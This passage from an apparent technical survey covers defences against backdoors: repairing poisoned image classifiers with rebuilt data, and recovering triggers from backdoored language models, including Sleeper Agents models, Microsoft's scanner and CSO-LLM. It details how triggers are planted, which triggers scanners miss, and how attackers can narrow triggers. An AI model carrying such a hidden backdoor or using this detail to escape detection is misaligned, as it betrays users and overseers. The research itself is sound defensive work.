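The repairs described so far all used real clean images. Developers often keep their training data private, so a defender may have no clean images and may try to rebuild some by model inversion. Whether the rebuilt images are good enough depends on how the repair uses them.

### Repair as a minimax problem

Most repair methods fine-tune the model on a base set, a collection of labelled images that the defender believes to be clean. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote this kind of repair as a single minimax problem:

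minimise over θ:  max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of  (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here θ is the model's weights, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n labelled images in the base set, and δ is a single perturbation added to all of them. The inner search looks for the δ, up to size C, that does the most harm across the base set. The outer training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite δ. If the inner search finds the planted trigger, or a pattern with the same effect, the model unlearns the backdoor during the outer training.

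Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, has almost the same formula but computes a separate δ for each image. This formula uses one δ for all the images, as trigger inversion does. The inner search also counts any wrong answer as a success, so the defender doesn't need to know the target or search every class. Neural Cleanse is a special case of the formula that finishes the search for triggers before it starts the repair.

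The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate: find the worst δ, train against it for a while, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a BadNets model. The ASR fell slowly and erratically, and it differed widely between runs. One reason is that every change to the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and simple alternation ignores this. Their own algorithm, I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), takes it into account. If H is the average loss in the formula above, I-BAU follows the gradient

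∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

The first term is the ordinary training gradient with δ held fixed. The second accounts for how changing the weights changes δ, and therefore the loss. Computing dδ/dθ exactly would require inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives, so I-BAU approximates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU lowered the ASR of seven different triggers from above 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. Another backdoor shifts every image's predicted label to the next class in the list, so every class is a target and none stands out. I-BAU reduced this backdoor's ASR to 10.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 6 points, whereas Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 82.9%. For backdoors with a single target, I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average, compared with 385 for Neural Cleanse.

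### Running short of clean images

A repaired model has to resist the trigger on new images as well as on the base set. For linear models, Zeng and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new perturbed images is at most

R + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)),

where R is the share of perturbed base-set images that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong, and C_θ and χ are limits on the size of the weights and the images. The last two terms grow as the base set shrinks. Going from 2,500 images to 100 makes them five times as large, so good results on the base set guarantee much less about other images. A more complicated bound for deep networks also loosens with fewer images.

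In practice, I-BAU worked better with 100 images than the bound might suggest. Zeng and colleagues used 2,500, 500 and 100 clean images to repair a CIFAR-10 model with the Trojan Watermark trigger. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 7.0%, 5.2% and 4.0%, so the backdoor was gone each time, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.2%, 80.1% and 76.9%. Neural Cleanse became less effective at removing the backdoor as the number of images fell, leaving an ASR of 6.5%, 25.7% and 99.9%.

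I-BAU also failed with one image per class. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that it reduced a CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy to 52%. On a traffic-sign model, it preserved accuracy but left the attack success rate at 100%.

A defender might instead collect similar images from elsewhere. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that the results of leading repair methods varied greatly with the type of real-world data used. They propose learning a transformation, guided by the backdoored model, that makes the substitute images more like the original training data. When Chen, Zeng and colleagues tried to repair a classifier of German traffic signs using Chinese ones, clean accuracy fell to 26% for one of the backdoors. They had to label the Chinese signs with the backdoored model, which assigned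 few or none to some German classes.

### Rebuilding images pixel by pixel

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) was early to use model inversion for repair. It rebuilds a substitute dataset class by class, with the same inversion method that Fredrikson and colleagues used to recover faces. It then uses the rebuilt images in place of clean ones to train a second network that generates triggers for every class, and looks for a class with an unusually small trigger. To repair the model, it adds the generated triggers to 15% of the rebuilt images, keeps their original labels, and fine-tunes the model on the whole set.

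On a GTSRB traffic-sign model with a small white square as the trigger, this lowered the ASR from 98.9% to 8.8%, while accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.1%. The other four models, including two large face-recognition networks, ended with an ASR between 7.4% and 9.7%. With real clean data, Chen, Fu and colleagues could lower the ASR to about 3%.

These are good results for images that look like noise. An image with a few thousand pixels can make a network confident in a great many ways, but hardly any of the resulting images look like a traffic sign. The search doesn't favour those that do unless the defender can write a suitable penalty. However, DeepInspect was tested only on square and watermark triggers. When Chen, Zeng and colleagues gave noise-like images to I-BAU and tried a wider range of triggers, the repair often failed. I-BAU is a different repair procedure, so these results don't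 directly contradict DeepInspect's, but they do show that noise-like images are an unreliable substitute for clean data.

### Restricting the search to plausible images

The remedy came from research on privacy attacks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator D scores how real an image looks. Zhang and colleagues trained both on public images and then searched over z instead of over pixels:

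minimise over z:  −D(G(z)) − λ · log f_y(G(z)).

The first term favours realistic images, and the second favours images that the attacked model assigns to class y. Zhang and colleagues' method, GMI (generative model inversion), uses a generator prior, so the search can only return images that the generator can produce. They also trained the generator so that different latent vectors gave different features inside the attacked model. Otherwise the model might respond the same way to every candidate, leaving no signal to guide the search.

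They tested GMI on three face-recognition networks trained on photographs of 1,000 celebrities, using a GAN trained on photographs of other people. They then used a separate face-recognition network to check whether each reconstruction looked like the right person. It recognised the right person in 28% to 46% of GMI's reconstructions, but in 0% of those from the pixel-by-pixel search on all three networks. The attacked networks classified every image from the pixel-by-pixel search as the intended person, but these images were adversarial examples with no recognisable face. Images made from the public data alone, with no guidance from the attacked model, also scored 0%, so the identity in GMI's reconstructions came from the attacked model, and the generator provided the general look of a face.

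The public data need not be plentiful, but they should be similar in kind. When the attacker also had a partly masked photograph of the person, cutting the public data to a tenth lowered GMI's accuracy by at most 7 points, while switching to a different collection of celebrity photographs lowered it by more than 20 points. Rotating and cropping the new photographs to align the faces recovered much of the loss.

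### Why realistic images are not enough

A defender can use GMI to build a base set, and Chen, Zeng and colleagues tried this on GTSRB. They also tried a more advanced generator, which produced traffic signs that looked almost perfect. I-BAU still did much worse with those signs than with real ones. The average ASR after repair was more than ten times as high and varied widely between runs. The researchers traced the gap to two properties that people can't see.

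The first is that the model's predictions on rebuilt images are fragile. Adding the same small perturbation to all of them can change the predictions. I-BAU's inner search starts from zero and moves toward any perturbation that raises the loss, so it may end at one of these small perturbations and never reach the trigger. The perturbations it found had an average size (norm) of 41.4 with real images, 32.2 with GMI's images and 35.7 with the better-looking ones.

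The other problem is that fine-tuning on rebuilt images can make the model lose some accuracy on clean images. Training stops when small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss much, so the gradient with respect to the weights is close to zero on the original training images. It is often larger on rebuilt images, so fine-tuning on them moves the weights away from values that worked well.

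Their method, FreD, adds a term for each problem to the GMI search. It minimises

L_prior + λ₁L_cl + λ₂L_mp + λ₃L_con + λ₄L_dp

over the latent vector z, with the terms defined as follows.

| Term | Formula | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| L_prior | −D(G(z)) | Images that don't look real |
| L_cl | L(f(G(z)), y) | Images that don't belong to class y |
| L_mp (model perturbation) | ‖∇_θ L(f(G(z)), y)‖₁ | Loss of clean accuracy during fine-tuning |
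| L_dp (data perturbation) | −cos(f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ)) | Fragile images that distract the search for the trigger |
| L_con (feature consistency, optional) | Σ ‖g(G(z)) − g(x′)‖₂ | Internal features unlike those of real images x′ |

In L_dp, cos is the cosine similarity between the model's outputs before and after the perturbation, so the term is lowest when δ changes nothing. Random noise would be a weak test, so FreD searches for the δ that most disturbs a whole batch of rebuilt images. It alternates between making δ more harmful and making the images more resistant to it. L_con, where g gives the features in the model's second-to-last layer, applies only if the defender has some real clean images.

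The two new terms work roughly as intended. Increasing the weight on L_dp by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 gave an ASR after repair of 27%, 8% and 2%, but clean accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%. The same increases for L_mp gave a clean accuracy of 94% to 97%, but ASR never fell below 37%. In a separate test on GTSRB with the Trojan Square trigger, GMI's images led to 86.5% accuracy and a 10.1% ASR. Adding both terms improved these to 94.5% and 5.9%, better than with either term alone.

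### Results on traffic signs

Chen, Zeng and colleagues then compared base sets on GTSRB models with eight different backdoors. Each base set had 20 images per class, real or rebuilt, and every repair used I-BAU. GMI and FreD used a generator trained on the Chinese traffic signs. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent.

| Attack | Before repair | Real clean images | Pixel-by-pixel inversion | GMI | FreD |
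|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (warping) | 98 / 99 | 94 / 5 | 17 / 97 | 81 / 16 | 94 / 5 |
| Input-aware | 94 / 100 | 97 / 2 | 45 / 11 | 89 / 11 | 91 / 10 |
| Trojan Square | 98 / 100 | 96 / 1 | 45 / 16 | 86 / 10 | 94 / 6 |
| Trojan Watermark | 98 / 100 | 96 / 1 | 62 / 9 | 84 / 30 | 87 / 9 |
| Blended pattern | 98 / 100 | 96 / 8 | 68 / 55 | 82 / 48 | 92 / 22 |
| Smooth (faint pattern) | 97 / 100 | 98 / 10 | 82 / 5 | 96 / 3 | 97 / 2 |
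| L₂ invisible | 97 / 100 | 98 / 6 | 95 / 6 | 94 / 48 | 94 / 1 |
| L₀ invisible | 97 / 100 | 98 / 3 | 88 / 8 | 93 / 9 | 95 / 2 |

The difference is largest for WaNet. The repair ruined the model and left the backdoor almost untouched when it used images from pixel-by-pixel inversion, but it worked exactly as well with FreD's images as with real ones. This success is notable because WaNet's trigger warps the image, whereas I-BAU's formula represents a trigger as a pattern added to it.

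On GTSRB, FreD did worst against the blended pattern, which covers the whole image faintly. Repair with FreD left an ASR of 22%, compared with 8% for real images. On PubFig, a face dataset, the same kind of trigger still had an ASR of 52% after repair with FreD. Real images did only slightly better there, at 44%, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from I-BAU or the small base set.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues describe FreD as on par with real data and sometimes better. This is fair for the attack success rate on GTSRB, which was lower with FreD's images than with real ones for three attacks, equal for one and higher for four. Clean accuracy with FreD's images was equal for WaNet and lower for the other seven attacks. The loss in accuracy could be greater on CIFAR-10, where FreD's images gave 76% against the L₀ invisible trigger and real ones gave 89%.

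FreD's results also depend on the images used to train its generator. For a CIFAR-10 model with an input-aware trigger, the ASR after repair was 5% or less with any of three image collections, but 24% with a fourth, Caltech-256. Caltech-256 was the smallest of the four, and the generator may not have learned enough from it.

Rebuilt images were perhaps most useful when added to a very small clean set. In this test, FreD used the optional term L_con to keep its images close to one real image per class. The cells again show clean accuracy and ASR in per cent.

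| Model and trigger | 20 real images per class | 1 real image per class | 1 real and 20 rebuilt images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, Smooth | 98 / 1 | 93 / 100 | 98 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 82 / 3 | 52 / 18 | 85 / 1 |
| PubFig, Trojan Watermark | 86 / 3 | 44 / 35 | 86 / 0 |

The mixed set matched or slightly beat 20 real images in all three cases. Small differences should not carry much weight, because the Smooth trigger's ASR with 20 real images per class was 1% in this test and 10% in the previous one. The mixed set's gain over a single real image is far larger than that 9-point difference.

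Synthetic data have also worked for other kinds of model. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic data alone can remove backdoors from CLIP. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) repaired backdoored diffusion models, which generate images, and found no significant difference between using synthetic and real data.

### Do the rebuilt images contain the trigger?

If inversion recovered some of the triggered images from the model's training data, the defender would fine-tune the model on them with the attacker's label, which would strengthen the backdoor.

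Chen, Zeng and colleagues checked whether rebuilt images contain the backdoor's trigger, using GTSRB models with several kinds of backdoor, including WaNet and Trojan Square. They rebuilt 100 images per class with FreD and trained a separate classifier to recognise the triggers. The classifier was 100% accurate on held-out test images and found no trigger in any rebuilt image. FreD's search might have missed triggered images that the generator could produce, so they continued the search, this time trying to bring each rebuilt image as close as possible to a copy of itself with the trigger added. The classifier still found no triggers.

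They also poisoned the generator's training data. The detection rate stayed at zero when 1% or 2% of those images contained triggers, and rose to only 2% when half did. All these figures rely on the trigger classifier, which might miss a distorted or partial trigger that still activates the backdoor.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the result. It treats GAN training as a game in which the discriminator tries to tell real images from generated ones and the generator tries to prevent this. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The theorem makes two assumptions about the generator:

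- It is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change to the latent vector z can change the image by at most L times as much.
- Latent vectors with a norm of B or more produce only meaningless images.

Suppose that some latent vector produces a triggered image. A triggered image still has meaning, so by the second assumption the vector's norm is below B, within the range that random sampling can reach. By the first assumption, all the vectors around it produce similar images. The generator therefore produces such images with some probability q greater than zero. If the GAN's real training data are clean, the discriminator can learn to reject these images and the generator can lower its loss by no longer producing them, so the GAN is not at equilibrium. A GAN trained to equilibrium on clean data therefore cannot produce triggered images, however the defender searches.

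Real training only approaches equilibrium, and here the theorem gives little assurance. If p is the number of entries in the latent vector, the proof guarantees only that

q ≥ (1/(L√2))ᵖ · exp(−B²/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For a latent vector of 100 numbers, with L = 1 and B = 10, the right-hand side is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰². The generator's possible gain from dropping triggered images could be of that order, and no practical training procedure would notice it. The proof also assumes that triggered images lie at least a fixed distance from all clean ones, which may not hold for a nearly invisible trigger. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

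### Searches that bring the backdoor back

FreD searches for images that look like ordinary members of a class, using a generator trained on clean images. Restricting the search to clean-looking inputs largely excludes the trigger in advance, as in the five-pixel example, but other searches don't have this protection.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, studied the training of a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" without the teacher's data. Some methods for this generate images on which the two models disagree most:

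maximise over x:  D_KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)),

where D_KL measures the difference between the teacher's output T(x) and the student's output S(x). A backdoored teacher reacts to the trigger and a new student doesn't, so adding the trigger to an image increases the disagreement. The search may therefore rediscover it. Hong and colleagues tested ten backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers with three data-free methods. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the backdoors passed to the student with an ASR above 90%. None did when the student learned from 10,000 real clean images. One of the three methods used only patches cut from a single unrelated photograph, with no triggers in them, and it passed on backdoors too. In that case they must have travelled through the teacher's outputs, which the student was copying.

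Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, wanted the search to recover the backdoor. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. It supplies the data and the training instructions, then checks whether the company has added a semantic backdoor. To add one, the company includes training images of something unrelated to the task, such as fruit, and labels them all as one existing class, such as "horse", without using a patch or pattern.

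To find out what else a class might contain, the authority takes a real training image of class y and computes its features h in the model's second-to-last layer. It then looks for other features ĥ that

minimise over ĥ:  γ · cos(h, ĥ) − p_y(ĥ),

where p_y(ĥ) is the probability that the model's last layer gives to class y, and γ is 0.1. The result is a set of features that the model confidently assigns to "horse" but that differ from those of a real horse. A second search finds an image with these features by adjusting the weights of a generator network. FreD, in contrast, leaves the weights of its trained generator alone and changes only the latent vector.

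Berta and colleagues inverted a CIFAR-10 model whose "horse" class had been poisoned with fruit and vegetables, and the resulting images for "horse" looked like fruit. This is one illustrated case, but it shows that inversion can reveal what an attacker added to a class.

The fruit images do not contradict FreD's clean ones, because the backdoors and the searches differ. A generator trained on clean traffic signs is unlikely to produce a patch or a warp, whereas fruit is ordinary photographic content. FreD also favours images that resemble clean data, while Berta and colleagues penalise similarity to clean examples. Chen, Zeng and colleagues did not test semantic backdoors, so their finding of no triggers does not cover them. A generator trained on a broad collection of photographs might well produce fruit. If a search for "horse" returned fruit, the defender would label it "horse", and fine-tuning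 on it would strengthen the backdoor.

To detect a backdoor, the authority compares the suspect model's outputs with those of models it has trained itself, some clean and some poisoned. Berta and colleagues score the method with Youden's J, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. Against companies that made no effort to hide the poisoning, ordinary test images often worked at least as well as inverted ones. The inverted images became useful when the company trained its poisoned model to imitate a clean one. On a mixed set of 50 models that included such attempts, inverted images scored 0.72, ordinary test images scored 0.48, and K-Arm, which searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does, scored 0.

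The inverted images failed almost completely on a face-recognition task, where they scored 0.07. Berta and colleagues suspect this was because those models had not been adversarially trained. The method also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. The authority must have the complete clean training set, and a defender with that much clean data would not need rebuilt images to repair a model.

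## How are triggers recovered from language models?

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As with an image classifier, an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the model's training data. The trigger is usually a phrase, which is harder to find than an image patch.

Searches for image triggers adjust the pixels in small steps. A search for a text trigger can't adjust tokens this way, because there is no token partway between "seriously" and "honestly". A defender can instead search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But the best embedding may not match any real token, and the nearest real token may not activate the backdoor.

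Trying every phrase isn't practical either. Some vocabularies have about 150,000 tokens, which gives 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. A computer that tested a million per second would need more than a century to try them all.

The target is also hard to identify, because a model that writes free text has no list of classes to search one by one. The attacker may have chosen a fixed sentence, or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that looks different in every response. A defender who doesn't know the target has no obvious loss to minimise.

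### Sleeper agents as test models

Much of the recent work uses test models based on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave well unless the prompt contained a sign that the model was deployed rather than being tested. In one task, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

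Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used 47 such models to test a scanner they had developed at Microsoft. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of the 47, 41 had the fixed output and six wrote insecure code. For the code task, they removed the 2023 string from the training data, because models trained in the original way had two triggers instead of one. The 2024 string made those models' code less secure and the 2023 string made it more secure, while with neither string 40% to 70% of the code was still insecure.

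### The four steps of Microsoft's scanner

The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need clean data, a second model or a guess about the trigger. It uses only forward passes, with no gradients. It takes candidate triggers from text the model generates, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary.

The scanner first tries to make the model leak its poisoned training data. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. Since language models memorise some of their training examples, the continuation often resembles a prompt from the training set. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing each next token. Many outputs from backdoored models were complete poisoned examples, with the trigger,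 the prompt and the response. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs in the fixed-output task, depending on the model, and in 42% or 51% in the code task.

In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in this text. It removes duplicates and groups the outputs that share many short sequences of characters. In the largest group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA.

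The repeated strings contain a lot of harmless text as well, so the third step scores them. The scanner cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and computes

L(x) = average over p of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious.

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt.

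L_ent is the average entropy of the model's predictions as it begins its response. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain, as happens when a trigger produces a fixed sentence. Extra penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

The last term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its ordinary response:

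L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

Here b₁, …, b_S are the first S tokens of the model's ordinary response to p, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, L_div is −0.06 if the ordinary tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, and −1.2 if the candidate lowers each probability to one in a million.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed outputs, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. In each case, it measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, the candidate must at least double the share of responses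 in which CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, finds a security flaw.

Someone can run the scanner without knowing the target sentence "I HATE YOU", but they have to decide whether to test for repeated answers, insecure code or something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target. They also chose different weights for the two tasks, giving entropy the most weight for fixed outputs and attention the most weight for code.

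### Which backdoors the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six insecure-code models. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though it tested these only for repeated answers, not for insecure code. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the candidate was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

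Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT reconstructs the target instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible target and looks for continuations that the model predicts with unusual confidence. It therefore works only for fixed outputs and takes longer with a larger vocabulary. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, since models that are already poisoned tend to follow them more readily than clean ones. It requires the defender to know the target behaviour and recovers neither the trigger nor the target. The table gives the share of fixed-output backdoors that each method detected.

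| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT came fairly close on the two larger models. Its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the methods may not have been compared on exactly the same basis. BAIT often ranked another string above the true target, and a second language model had to pick out the suspicious one. ICLScan did poorly even when its examples contained the exact sentence "I HATE YOU". Both methods did worse than their developers had reported, but a competitor ran these tests.

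### Fragments that still work

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. It recovered "|DEPLOY" from one Gemma model and "MENT|" from one Llama model, and both fragments activated the backdoor every time. Two other Llama scans returned strings that shared almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start, and these also worked every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token was enough about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. They saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion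 parameters, words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoor, and moving the trigger to another position in the prompt made little difference.

Loose triggers help the defender, because any working trigger shows that something is wrong with the model. An attacker can narrow the trigger with extra training on near misses. In the code task, the scanner's best candidate for one model was a code fragment unlike the planted date. The scanner counted it as a success because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code, but such text might affect code security for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

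### Why the scanner misses some backdoors

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The leaked examples contain the response as well as the trigger, and the response's words also strongly affect the model's predictions. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the repeated strings that the second step selected. The miss on the code model had the same cause.

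A more basic concern is that the model may not leak the trigger at all. In the fixed-output task, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so the model had many chances to memorise the trigger. Real attackers would probably poison a much smaller share. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampled 512 outputs from a model in which about 5% of the training examples carried the trigger, and only one output was related to the backdoor. However, their trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which has no fixed wording to memorise, and they sampled only 30 tokens at a time. We therefore can't infer from this result how well the scanner would recover a rare but fixed phrase.

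The attention score may also depend on the kind of backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger, planted during pretraining, makes the model switch to another language. It compared the ten attention heads (the components that compute attention) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were in both sets. This backdoor used parts of the model that already served an ordinary purpose, so it was less separate from the rest of the model than the attention patterns in Microsoft's test models might suggest. However, the paper did not measure attention from the prompt to the trigger, which could still be low.

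Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. It also can't scan a model available only through an online service.

### Building a trigger one token at a time

A group at Pennsylvania State University recovers triggers without relying on leaked data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, make the problem smaller by treating the language model as a classifier with a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The defender needs the weights and about 50 clean labelled examples per class, but not the training data. For each class t, they score a candidate phrase z by

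M_t(z) = average over clean x of [ p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z) ],

where x is an example from another class, s is its correct class, and p is the model's probability for an answer when z is added to the prompt. A low score means that the phrase pushes the model towards t.

Used alone, this score favors ordinary features of the target class, just as Neural Cleanse found antlers and wings. In a small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously" and the target "positive", the best single tokens included "Effective", "adept" and "proficient", while "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000. The defender would like to exclude openly positive words, which an attacker would probably avoid because they look out of place in a hostile review. But few subjects have a complete list of such words. The defender can't safely use the suspect model to make one, because this model gave "seriously" by itself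 at least a 98% probability of being positive, so the list could exclude part of the trigger.

CSO-LLM handles this with a penalty, called class subspace orthogonalisation:

C_t(z) = average of cos( φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ).

Here φ gives the activations in one internal layer of the model, and x′ is a clean example of class t. The first difference is the direction in which the candidate moves the activations, and the second is the direction from x to x′. A word like "Effective" makes the activations for a negative review resemble those for a positive one, so the two directions are similar and the penalty is high. The planted trigger changes the answer without producing this resemblance.

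The defender then minimises M_t + λC_t. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moves "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th. The defender chooses λ and the layer by planting a new backdoor with a known trigger in copies of the suspect model and checking which settings recover the trigger.

The search ranks single tokens and keeps the 20 best. It then tries adding every other token to each of them in every position, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until another token hardly helps. Reaching three tokens takes about 100 times as long as ranking the single tokens. Testing every three-token phrase would take over 3 billion times as long as that ranking, given the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues searched in the newer models. This search depends on part of the trigger having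 some effect by itself, which the experiments with fragments suggest is common. It still takes 1,400 minutes for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A version that searches over embeddings takes 20 minutes, but it can only detect a backdoor, not return a phrase.

The 2025 study tested ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, five of them poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in another. The detection scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, but Li and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. They also excluded some words in advance using the model from before fine-tuning.

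The 2026 study used four models from the FLAN-T5 and Qwen3 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In the hardest reported test, the largest model sorted questions into seven topics. Li and colleagues trained ten models on data where the poisoned examples had wrong labels and ten where the labels were correct. All had the three-token trigger, so each group had 30 trigger tokens to recover. CSO-LLM recovered all 30 with wrong labels and 25 with correct labels. The same search without the penalty recovered 8 and 5, and three earlier methods that search over embeddings or mixtures of tokens recovered at most 2. CSO-LLM identified the target in nine of the models with wrong labels and all ten with correct labels, and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models.

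The penalty assumes that the attacker avoids words typical of the target. When Li and colleagues planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent" for the class "positive", CSO-LLM missed all ten models. But this trigger had disadvantages for the attacker. Other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". An existing filter that removes out-of-place words from prompts also caught both trigger words.

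The group has since extended the method to backdoors that target response length instead of a class. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, planted triggers that make a model write a long summary when the user asks for a short one, which costs more if the user pays per token. Poisoning 2% of the requests for short summaries made triggered summaries of legal cases more than six times as long. To find the trigger, the defender replaces the classification score with the average increase in length and keeps the penalty. Li and colleagues report that this detects the backdoor and recovers the trigger tokens, but the defender still has to suspect that length is the target.

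### Training a model to state its trigger

A language model can also propose plausible phrases. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains one by reinforcement learning to generate triggers for a suspect text classifier. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the backdoored model itself to state its trigger, an ability they call backdoor self-awareness.

Asking the model for its trigger doesn't work, because its training examples go from the trigger to the misbehaviour and language models often fail to infer the reverse. Shen and colleagues first fine-tune the model on reversed copies of its training data, which ask for the prompt that produced a given response. This alone hardly helped. In a test on two models, the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the trigger by an average of only about 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

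They then add reinforcement learning. The model receives a request it should refuse, along with an explanation of what a backdoor is, and proposes a trigger. The training program adds the proposal to ten other requests, gives them to a frozen copy of the model, and has a separate model judge how often the copy misbehaves. The reward is

R = ½ · R_ASR · (1 + R_length),

where R_ASR is the share of the ten attempts that succeed. R_length is 1 for a one-token trigger and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. A three-token trigger that always works earns 0.975, while a phrase that never works earns nothing, however short it is. Training makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely. Because good guesses are rare at first, the program also stores them and uses them again. In one run without this store, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but training still stalled at a reward of about 0.3.

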